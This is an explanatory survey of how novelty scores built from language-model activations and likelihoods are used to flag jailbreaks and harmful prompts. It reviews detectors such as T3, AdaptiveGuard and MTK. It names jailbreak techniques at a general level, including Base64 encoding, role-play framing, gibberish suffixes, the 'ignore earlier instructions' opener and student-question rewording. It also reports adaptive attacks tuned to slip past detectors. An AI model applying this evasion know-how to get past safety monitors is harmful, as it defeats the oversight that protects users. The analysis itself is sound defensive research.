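# Harmful prompts that look familiar to a model's own activations, and what they mean for novelty scores

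## How a model's own activations are used to score how familiar a prompt is

A novelty score measures how unusual an input is compared with a collection of inputs chosen as normal. In machine learning, identifying unusual inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the normal collection, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Much of this work relies on a distance measure that P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936.

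For large language models, the inputs are prompts, and the interest in novelty comes mostly from safety. Developers put their models through refusal training, which *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes as training models to decline unsafe queries. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful answer from a model that would ordinarily refuse. If jailbreaks look unusual, a developer might catch them by measuring how unusual each prompt is. An evaluator can use the same measurement to check whether the prompts in a safety test closely resemble those in the refusal training, because a good result on such a test is weak evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts. Both can take the measurement from the model itself, which computes a detailed internal description of every prompt it reads.

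### From a prompt to a point

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the activations. A vector of d numbers specifies a point in d-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. In current models, d is usually in the thousands.

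A prompt of fifty tokens therefore yields fifty vectors at every layer, which have to be reduced to one before the prompt can get a single score. One way is to keep only the vector at the last token, which the model computes after reading everything before it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a system for screening prompts, averages the vectors of all the tokens at the second-to-last layer. The choice of layer matters too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared layers in models of several sizes and got its best detection from the middle layers of the largest, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computed its reference statistics at each layer.

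The reference set is the set of prompts whose activations or likelihoods define what counts as familiar. The developer or evaluator runs each prompt through the model once and stores the resulting cloud of points. A new prompt becomes a new point, and its score is some measure of its distance from the cloud. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the prompt counts as unusual.

A novelty score is self-referential when its points come from the model under evaluation, which may also go on to answer the prompt. An external novelty score takes its points from another source. For example, *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called T3 that computes its score using three separate text encoders (models that turn text into vectors), without using the model it protects. The arithmetic below is the same for both kinds of score.

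### Distance from the mean

The simplest measure is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the centre of the cloud, but it ignores the cloud's shape. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the reference prompts varied independently along each axis around a mean of (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. But (2, 0) is only one standard deviation out along the first axis, and many reference prompts lie that far out. The point (0, 2) is four standard deviations out along the second axis, where there are almost no reference prompts.

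Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring in units of the reference set's own spread. For an activation vector x, a reference mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much the reference activations vary in each dimension, and how they vary together), the distance is

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

In the example, Σ is diagonal, with variances 4 and 0.25, so multiplying by its inverse divides each squared deviation by the variance along that axis. The point (2, 0) gets a score of √(4/4) = 1, and (0, 2) gets √(4/0.25) = 4. Some works omit the square root, which would make these scores 1 and 16 but keep prompts in the same order.

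Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this measure to the internal features of neural networks that classify images. They noted that it corresponds to the log of the probability density if the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The density then falls off as exp(−D²/2), so it is about 1,800 times as high around (2, 0) as around (0, 2).

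Correcting for shape makes a large difference with real text. Ganguly and colleagues scored 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones by their distance from the mean of the safe texts. A random toxic text was farther from that mean than a random safe text 94% of the time by Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for shape, and 73% of the time by Euclidean distance, which does not.

A Mahalanobis distance of 4 is unusually large in two dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, the small deviations along all the axes add up, and an ordinary point from a Gaussian cloud is about √1024 = 32 from the mean. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in 10,000 safe prompts, each represented by 1,024 numbers. 90% of the prompts lay in a shell around the mean. You can therefore tell whether a score is unusual only by comparing it with the scores of the reference prompts.

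### Distance from the neighbours

Mahalanobis distance in this form summarises the reference set by one centre and one shape, which works badly if the set has several clusters. If half the reference prompts are cookery questions and half are tax questions, the centre falls in the gap between them. A prompt that landed there would score zero, the most familiar score possible, even though no reference prompt is near it.

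Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, did away with the assumed shape. Their method first rescales every vector to length 1. It then measures the Euclidean distance from the new point z to every reference point, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and keeps the k-th:

$$r_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2 .$$

If k were 1, a single outlier in the reference set would make every input near it look familiar. With k at 50 or 200, the values that Sun and colleagues chose for two image datasets, a new input looks familiar only if at least that many reference points are close to it. On the first of those datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score also accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, and the Mahalanobis score accepted 38%. The nearest-neighbour method requires the user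 to keep the whole reference set and search it for every new input, though modern search software does this in milliseconds.

Researchers disagree about whether either kind of distance amounts to novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance shows only whether an input produces features far from those of the training data.

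### Likelihood

A language model also allows a measurement with no geometry in it. Its basic operation is to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far, and one can therefore look up the probability it gave to every token that actually occurs in a prompt. For a prompt of N tokens the average token log-likelihood is

$$\bar{\ell}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

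Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative, and a more surprising prompt has a lower average. Most papers convert this average into perplexity, exp(−ℓ̄), which rises with surprise. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at a perplexity of k, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. For example, if the model gives the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the average log-likelihood is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

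Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short strange passage in a long normal one. If ninety tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 10 and ten tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 10,000, the hundred tokens together have a perplexity of about 20. So *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) both describe a windowed version, which computes perplexity over short stretches and uses the highest value.

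The two distances measure familiarity against reference prompts that the evaluator picks and can swap for others. A likelihood score instead reflects everything the model learned from in training, and reference prompts only help set the threshold. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity (low likelihood), so a perplexity filter would flag many innocent prompts.

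### Thresholds and errors

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a standard way to set the threshold. The evaluator chooses α, the share of familiar inputs they are willing to flag by mistake, and computes the k-th-neighbour distance for each of the n reference inputs. The threshold is the distance at position n(1 − α) when these distances are sorted in ascending order. With 10,000 reference prompts and α = 0.05, that is the 9,500th distance, and 500 of the reference prompts lie beyond it. Every stored point is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so Ganguly and colleagues split their reference set into two halves to remove this bias.

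The procedure uses no harmful prompts. It roughly determines how often ordinary prompts will cause a false alarm, as long as future ordinary prompts resemble the reference set, but it doesn't determine how many harmful prompts the detector will catch.

*Baseline Defenses* set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so every request in that collection passes the filter. The filter was meant to catch the output of automated attacks, which often looks like gibberish. Even at that threshold, it flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, averaged over the models tested.

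The most common measure of how well a score separates harmful prompts from benign ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, computed on a test set with both. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the comparison of toxic and safe texts above, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and Euclidean distance had 0.733.

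AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. The false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95) measures performance at one demanding setting. It is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose a test has 20 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. Eighteen of the harmful prompts score above every benign prompt, and the other two score above only 50 of the benign prompts. The harmful prompt scores higher in 18 × 100 + 2 × 50 = 1,900 of the 2,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so AUROC is 0.95. But catching 95% of the harmful prompts means catching 19 of the 20, which requires a threshold low enough to flag 50 benign prompts as well. FPR@95 is therefore 50%, which is too high for a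 public chatbot.

Sun and colleagues report a figure with nearly the same name, FPR95, which readers comparing papers could confuse with this one. It swaps the roles of familiar and unusual inputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unusual inputs that also pass. In the example, letting 95 of the 100 benign prompts through also lets through the two harmful prompts in the middle, so the result is 10%, compared with 50% under the earlier convention for the same detector and test set.

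The detector reduces the prompt to a single number before any measure of error is applied. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this hides what kind of novelty the prompt has.

### Novelty scores and probes

A novelty score needs only reference prompts, unlike a probe, which needs examples of what it is meant to find. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, using prompts with labels such as "harmful" and "benign".

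Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They run labelled prompts through the model, collect the activations at a layer in the middle, and fit the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a single vector of weights w and computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j ,$$

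where x_j is the activation vector at the j-th of n tokens. A further function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and if this exceeds a threshold the developer can step in before the model answers. Probes are cheap to run because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Self-referential novelty scores share that advantage.

Labels let a probe learn which direction separates harmful prompts from benign ones, which can greatly improve detection. Suppose that in a space of 1,024 dimensions, harmful prompts differ from benign ones along only one direction, by four standard deviations. A probe that has learned this direction separates the two groups almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance instead gives deviations in all directions equal weight. Its square averages 1,024 for benign prompts, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift raises that average by only 16,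 which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the other 1,023 directions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* tested how well attempts to provoke harmful replies could be distinguished from the ordinary requests for assistance in its helpfulness data, which served as the reference set. The score was the squared Mahalanobis distance minus the same quantity computed as if all dimensions varied independently. With no harmful examples, the best AUROC was about 0.85. Ten harmful prompts raised it to 0.94. With ten examples, a model of 13 million parameters reached 0.86, roughly matching the best result from a far larger model with none.

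One reason to accept a novelty score's weaker result is that it measures distance from ordinary requests, so it could in principle detect kinds of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet. A probe depends on the harmful prompts available to train it, but it can detect a harmful prompt that is otherwise unremarkable. Both are latent-space checks, a term that covers any test on a model's activations. The term excludes perplexity filters, which use the model's output probabilities.

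### An alarm and a ruler

In deployment, a high novelty score flags a prompt for possible blocking or closer review. The score is measured against a reference set of benign traffic, or the closest substitute the developer can assemble. For T3, Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 prompts drawn equally from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of everyday instructions, and excluded anything harmful, toxic or adversarial.

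In evaluation, the same calculation measures how far prompts already known to be harmful are from those used in the model's safety training. The natural reference set is therefore the safety training data, which includes harmful prompts paired with refusals.

Researchers have measured closeness to safety data in more than one way. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) paired 7,774 harmful prompts with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, and compared these pairs with the data for a later round of training. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *GR-SAP* (2026) compared whole datasets, using a statistic called MAUVE to measure how close other safety datasets were to OLMo 2's original safety data, separately for queries and responses.

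Evaluators often lack access to the right reference set. Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety-trained model partly because the developers of most such models do not publish how they trained them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with pre-training data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language, so in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* they used the model's own perplexity as a substitute. They checked this substitute on the OLMo models, whose pre-training text is public, and found that perplexity correlated highly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in that text.

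Their results also give a reason to measure familiarity. On one set of simple statements, probes on a Llama model's activations distinguished true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The probes got steadily worse as typos, unusual word order or translation raised the statements' perplexity, even though most of these changes preserved the meaning. The experiment concerned truth and pre-training text, so it doesn't show that refusals weaken in the same way as prompts get further from safety training, but evaluators have good reason to test whether they do.

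A prompt can thus be familiar because it resembles benign traffic or because it resembles the safety training data. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions should lie far from recipes and homework questions but very close to the safety training data, which contains many similar requests. A harmful request written as a routine office task could lie close to benign traffic but far from anything the model has been trained to refuse. The same ambiguity affects detectors of the kind used in deployment. *AdaptiveGuard* scores a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the mean of its safe training prompts or the mean of its unsafe ones, whichever is smaller. It therefore treats a well-known type of attack as in-distribution, while T3 is designed to place the same attack outside the distribution.

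An operator who uses novelty scores to flag unusual prompts can take a low score as a reason to let the prompt through. For an evaluator measuring how unfamiliar a prompt is, a low score means that the model was probably trained on something similar, so a refusal is weak evidence about how it handles less familiar requests.

A prompt may draw harmful output from a model and still score as familiar. An attacker may also have optimised it to do both. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* acknowledged in 2023 that attackers could do the same against perplexity filters.

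## The view that harmful prompts give themselves away by being unusual

Most guardrails, the filters that screen prompts before a model answers them, learn from examples of known harm. Defenders have to keep adding examples, because an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the existing ones miss. Ganguly and colleagues propose that defenders instead describe normal use and flag whatever departs from it. Such a detector needs no harmful examples, and defenders don't have to guess what form the next attack will take.

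A small experiment in *AdaptiveGuard* illustrates the problem with learning from known harm. LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known guardrail, caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* then disguised the same requests in three ways that jailbreakers already use. LlamaGuard caught 50% of them inside a role-play template, 20% when they were hidden in computer code and 12% in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A detector that reacted to strange form could have caught the Base64 prompts without having seen one before.

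The proposal works only if attacks are unusual. Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are out-of-distribution "by definition", because a prompt has to deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses.

### The typical set

In information theory, the "typical set" is the set of outcomes that a random source almost always produces. It may not include the most probable single outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and you flip it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. Almost every run has between 80 and 98 heads, because there are so many more sequences of that kind. Seeing 100 heads would be a good reason to suspect a different coin.

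Ganguly and colleagues apply the idea to prompts. They argue that an encoder places legitimate prompts in a fairly concentrated region, even though those prompts vary a great deal on the surface. Safe prompts form a shell around their mean, so a prompt at the centre would be unlike any of them. Their method, T3, therefore uses a prompt's neighbours and ignores its distance from the centre.

### How T3 measures typicality

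T3's three text encoders are Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. Since none of them is the guarded model, T3's results are only indirect evidence about scores computed from a model's own activations.

T3 uses each encoder to compare m reference prompts with a batch of n test prompts. It draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. It draws a ball around every test prompt in the same way, using the nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. It then computes four features for each test prompt. The last column of the table below gives their expected values for k = 5 and m = n = 1,000.

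| Feature | Value for one test prompt | Expected value if both groups share a source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | Approaches 1 as m grows | No exact value |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by km | 1/m | 0.001 (5 balls) |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the prompt's own ball | k/n | 0.005 (5 prompts) |
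| Coverage | 1 if the prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | At most 1 − (1 − k/n)^m | At most 0.993 |

The value for recall follows from a symmetry argument. Suppose all the prompts come from the same source, and one reference prompt and n − 1 test prompts are ranked by their distance from another test prompt. The reference prompt is equally likely to take any of the n places, so its chance of being among the k nearest is k/n. Swapping the roles of test and reference prompts gives the value for density.

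When the sources differ, the features move away from these values. If a share α of harmful prompts lies where safe prompts never occur, average precision falls to 1 − α in a large sample. Coverage can fall even if harmful and safe prompts occupy the same region in different proportions. Let r(y) be the density of safe prompts at point y divided by the density of harmful ones, and let λ be the ratio m/n. For large samples, the expected coverage of harmful prompts is

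$$1-\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\right],$$

which is always below the value for safe prompts, 1 − e^(−λk), unless the two densities match.

This result describes averages over many prompts, but a guardrail has to judge one prompt at a time. Suppose k = 5 and m = n, half the harmful prompts lie where r = 0.5, and the other half lie where r = 1.5. Coverage is then 95.9% for harmful prompts and 99.3% for safe ones. With enough prompts, you could be confident that the two collections differ. But about 96 of every 100 harmful prompts would still have a safe prompt in their ball, as nearly all safe prompts would.

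T3 combines four features from each of three encoders to get more information about each prompt. It fits a density model to the resulting twelve numbers, using safe prompts only. Ganguly and colleagues try a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe values as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around them. A prompt gets a high score if its twelve numbers are improbable under the model.

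### What T3 detected

T3's best results are on toxic language. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the SVM version had an AUROC between 0.963 and 0.994. Its FPR@95 was 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, and 3.5% on a hate speech collection by Davidson and colleagues.

Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement on the best alternative, but they compare T3 with DuoGuard, a guardrail that scored 75.2%. Perspective API, a commercial service for scoring comments, had a better score of 51.7% in the same table, and T3's improvement over it is about 26-fold. On CivilComments, another of the six collections, Perspective API did slightly better than T3.

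Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the false alarm rate among safe prompts, but some of their numbers only fit the reversed measure that Sun and colleagues use, which is the share of harmful prompts that are missed when 95% of safe ones pass. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the reported FPR@95 was 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but not a whole number of the 250 safe prompts. In a test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the reported 22.17% is 133 of the 600 and again fits no whole number out of 1,500. If they used the reversed measure throughout, T3 missed 2.0% of the OffensEval posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts, which would still be a strong result. AUROC is the same under both definitions, so it is the safer figure to compare.

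The toxic collections are also an easy test in one respect, because several of them consist of social media posts, while the reference prompts are instructions to an assistant. An insult on Twitter differs from an instruction in both form and content, and we can't tell from a high AUROC which difference T3 detected. Testing T3 on harmless tweets as well would have helped to separate the two. The same doubt applies to T3's AUROC of over 0.99 on harmful prompts about code and human resources, since ordinary prompts on those subjects may also look unusual next to general-purpose instructions.

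Collections of harmful requests are a closer match in form, and results on them are much more mixed. On AdvBench, T3 had an AUROC of about 0.97 and an FPR@95 of about 16% with the mixture model. On HarmBench, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.81. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, it was between 0.58 and 0.68. PolyGuard, a guardrail trained on harmful examples, had a higher AUROC than either version of T3 on four of the six collections in this group.

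T3 did better on OR-Bench, where both safe and toxic prompts touch on sensitive subjects. Its AUROC was 0.91 with the mixture and 0.93 with the SVM. This is perhaps the best evidence for the method, because form alone is less likely to explain it. However, T3 first learned from 3,500 safe prompts taken from OR-Bench. An operator who wants similar results would need a reference set that covers the borderline prompts their users send.

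Describing normal use is itself difficult. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate the preferred and rejected responses in hh-rlhf, a dataset that Anthropic released for training assistants, and no method did much better than guessing. They attribute this to the amount of toxic content in the preferred responses. Yet in their appendix they list hh-rlhf as one of four sources for the reference set. In the main text, they name only three sources and rule out toxic material.

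Some of T3's accuracy may also come from the way benchmarks group prompts. Recall and coverage depend on a ball around each prompt, and the other prompts in the test batch determine its size. Harmful prompts in a benchmark often resemble one another, so their balls may be small and contain few reference prompts. A single attack among thousands of ordinary requests would have different neighbours. When Ganguly and colleagues kept only precision and density, which don't depend on the rest of the batch, FPR@95 on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%.

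### Harmful requests that look more typical than safe ones

Ganguly and colleagues also tested conventional novelty scores on vectors from one of the encoders, and these results fit the view less well than T3's results do. The table gives AUROC on the six collections of harmful requests. ViM mostly measures how much of a vector lies outside the main directions in which safe texts vary, and fDBD uses the distance to a classifier's decision boundary.

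| Collection | T3, mixture | T3, SVM | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | ViM | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
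| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. MaliciousInstruct consists of direct requests for help with things like malware and fraud, which nobody had disguised or optimised to look familiar. ViM's AUROC on this collection is 0.14, so if you pick one of these requests and one safe prompt at random, the safe prompt looks more unusual 86% of the time. In the main comparison of nine conventional scores on six collections, 41 of the 54 results are below 0.5.

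A poor fit between the scores and text can explain at most part of these results. Most of the scores come from research on image classifiers and need outputs that a text encoder doesn't produce. Ganguly and colleagues supplied those outputs by training a small classifier to tell safe texts from synthetic background data, and a badly chosen background could have distorted the scores. But they also applied Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, which need no classifier, directly to the text vectors. Mahalanobis distance still fell below 0.5 on five of the six collections, and nearest-neighbour distance on four.

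A weak encoder is another possible explanation. Ganguly and colleagues repeated some tests with encoders of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion, and the conventional scores improved only a little. Those tests covered toxic language but not the collections of harmful requests, so they can't settle the matter. With either of the larger encoders, the FPR@95 of T3's SVM version on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3's advantage comes from its method and not from the encoder. T3 did keep a large lead over the conventional scores, but its accuracy clearly depends on which encoders it uses.

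The most likely explanation is that the scores respond more to form and general subject than to harm. Requests in MaliciousInstruct are instructions in ordinary English, like most of the reference set, while safe prompts come in many lengths and styles, and some lie far from the average. The results for Mahalanobis distance fit this pattern. Its AUROC was 0.944 in the previous section's demonstration, which compared toxic texts with safe instructions, but only 0.62 to 0.73 on the six toxic collections and 0.22 to 0.54 on harmful requests. The formula was the same each time, but the texts being compared were different.

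fDBD is an exception. It beat both versions of T3 on MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, but it fell below 0.5 on three of the six toxic collections. So even among scores that use the same vectors, there is no agreement about which harmful texts are unusual.

### A guardrail that learns from what it flags

*AdaptiveGuard* instead uses novelty to decide when to train its guardrail further. The guardrail, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also computes the distance described in the previous section, from each prompt to whichever group of training prompts is nearer, the safe or the unsafe. If a prompt is unusual by this measure, another round of training updates a small part of the guardrail's parameters. "Adaptive" here means that the guardrail adapts, whereas in an adaptive test the attacker does.

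This design only partly follows the original proposal, because the guardrail learns from harmful examples, but it performs well. Its training data includes unsafe prompts and a separate set of jailbreaks, which serve as examples of out-of-distribution prompts. It detected 95.5% of jailbreaks of kinds it had not seen before, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. After all the updates, its median F1 score (a combined measure of how many unsafe prompts it catches and how often its flags are correct) was 85% on the original kinds of prompt.

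Novelty detection triggers learning here, so it doesn't have to catch every attack. If some examples of a new attack look strange enough to flag, the guardrail can learn to recognise others. But it doesn't update on prompts that seem familiar, so if every example of an attack looks like ordinary traffic, the guardrail never learns from the attack and has only its existing classifier to rely on. The paper's three research questions cover detection, speed of learning and retention of earlier knowledge, but not what happens when an attacker writes prompts to stay under the distance threshold.

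### Unusual paths through the model

A prompt could look familiar at one layer of a model and strange at another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build a detector on this possibility in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. The detector reads the activations of the model it guards, so its score is self-referential.

The detector, MTK, stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's activation at the last token, then averages the positions of the ten nearest benign prompts in that ranking. If the ten nearest prompts of any kind are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 100 malicious prompts are nearer than any benign one, the average is at least 105.5. Zhang and colleagues call the series of averages across layers a trajectory.

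Benign prompts should have low numbers throughout. According to Zhang and colleagues, a jailbreak tends to sit near malicious prompts in some earlier layers and then drift towards benign ones in deeper layers, where the model settles on an answer. MTK flags trajectories that differ from those of benign prompts. It uses an isolation forest, a method that splits the data at random and treats points isolated after only a few splits as anomalies. MTK trains the forest only on benign trajectories. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it does need the 800 malicious prompts as landmarks.

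Across four models and ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 and beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. With a threshold that flagged 5% of benign prompts, it caught 95% of one common type of jailbreak on Llama 2. It also flagged only 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. That last figure makes MTK look somewhat better than it is, because a quarter of the benign bank consisted of prompts of this kind from the same benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues used only those that the model had been willing to answer.

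Like T3, MTK depends on its reference prompts. With 200 prompts of each type in the bank, average AUROC on three jailbreaks fell from 0.94 to 0.84. When the reference prompts came from other public datasets, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. At a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of benign prompts, MTK caught 19% of the jailbreaks, though the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared it with caught even fewer.

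Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the attacker has full access to the model and the detector, and optimises each prompt to get a harmful answer and to look benign to the detector. On average across four earlier detectors, 60% of attempts on Llama 2 and 88% on another model, Vicuna, got a harmful answer and escaped detection. Against MTK, the figures were 17% and 13%.

This is the best evidence so far that an attacker can have trouble making a prompt look normal. But MTK's ranks change in jumps, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't optimise against them directly. They tried three approximations instead, all built on the same underlying attack, and the low success rate may partly reflect how good those approximations were. Even so, about one attempt in six succeeded on Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might keep a prompt's activations among benign neighbours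 at every layer and still produce harmful output.

### Whether attacks have to be unusual

The claim that attacks are unusual by definition is true of some attacks. A request in Base64 has to look different from ordinary language, because the encoding hides the request from the model's safety training. The same goes for attacks that add a string of gibberish to a request. This gives detectors an advantage, since making the prompt look normal would mean removing the part that makes the attack succeed.

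Other attacks use fluent English, including persuasive prompts and a method called HILL, which turns a harmful demand into a student's question. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 HILL prompts and got an AUROC of 0.98, which they take as evidence that even innocent-looking attacks stand out. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on persuasive prompts and got AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94. So fluent attacks can be unusual too, but these results come from particular sets of prompts, and harmful prompts aren't unusual by definition. The HILL prompts also share a style that sets them apart from the safe prompts in that test, which all came from Dolly. Ganguly and colleagues describe HILL prompts as crafted to evade this kind of detection, but nobody wrote them to evade T3 specifically, and the experiments by T3's developers didn't include attacks adapted to it.

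The argument seems to treat distance from the safety training data and distance from benign traffic as the same thing. A successful jailbreak usually exploits a gap in the safety training data, but it can still resemble the prompts that ordinary users send, and that resemblance can help it get an answer. Some jailbreaks don't need a gap in the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe a class of attacks that set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe, for example by telling it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes.

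A more defensible version of the view is that harmful prompts are unusual because they are infrequent, not by definition. Few ordinary users ask how to write malware, so such requests should be rare in a good sample of normal traffic. A detector can flag them only if its distance measure gives enough weight to how they differ from normal requests. The conventional scores evidently gave this difference too little weight on MaliciousInstruct.

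The frequency argument is strongest when normal use is narrow. Ganguly and colleagues found that if the reference set contains only mathematics problems, almost every method, including conventional scores that did badly elsewhere, can pick out prompts about cookery or philosophy. A company whose chatbot has one purpose could benefit from this. The guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* grew out of work on an assistant for customers of an Australian toll road operator, where a request for bomb-making instructions would be clearly unusual. But the paper's example of an attack on that assistant asks how to drive through a toll point without paying. It opens with an order to ignore earlier instructions, which might make it look unusual. Without that opening, it would be much like the questions about tolls that the assistant normally answers.

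## The view that these scores do not measure novelty, attacker or not

Li and colleagues argue that novelty scores would miss some novel inputs even if nobody disguised anything. The user of a score wants to know whether an input comes from somewhere other than the reference set, but distance between activations measures whether the input produces activations unlike those of the reference set. The two often go together, but an input can meet one condition without meeting the other.

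One of their examples is a model trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a photograph of a dog as a truck, because some of the features that separate trucks from cars happen to fit the dog. Dogs are easy to distinguish from vehicles, but a model can learn to sort vehicles without learning that difference.

### Differences that a model hasn't learned

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network to sort photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out photographs of dogs, a class the network had never seen. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A plot of the activations showed the dogs overlapping almost entirely with the cats. A network can presumably separate cats from airplanes and trucks by detecting features like fur and legs, which dogs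 also have.

No distance formula can recover a difference that the activations don't contain. To estimate how often that difference is missing, Li and colleagues recorded the activations of four networks on familiar and unfamiliar images. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the two groups of activations apart, and tested it on images it hadn't seen. A real detector gets no unfamiliar examples in advance, so the oracle's AUROC should be about the best that any detector using those activations could achieve. Li and colleagues call the gap between that and a perfect score irreducible error. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate familiar images from those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories.

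Because the oracle is linear, it gives an estimate of the limit rather than a strict bound. If unfamiliar inputs were scattered evenly in a wide ring around the familiar ones, distance from the centre would separate the two groups even though no straight boundary could.

### Differences that get lost in the sum

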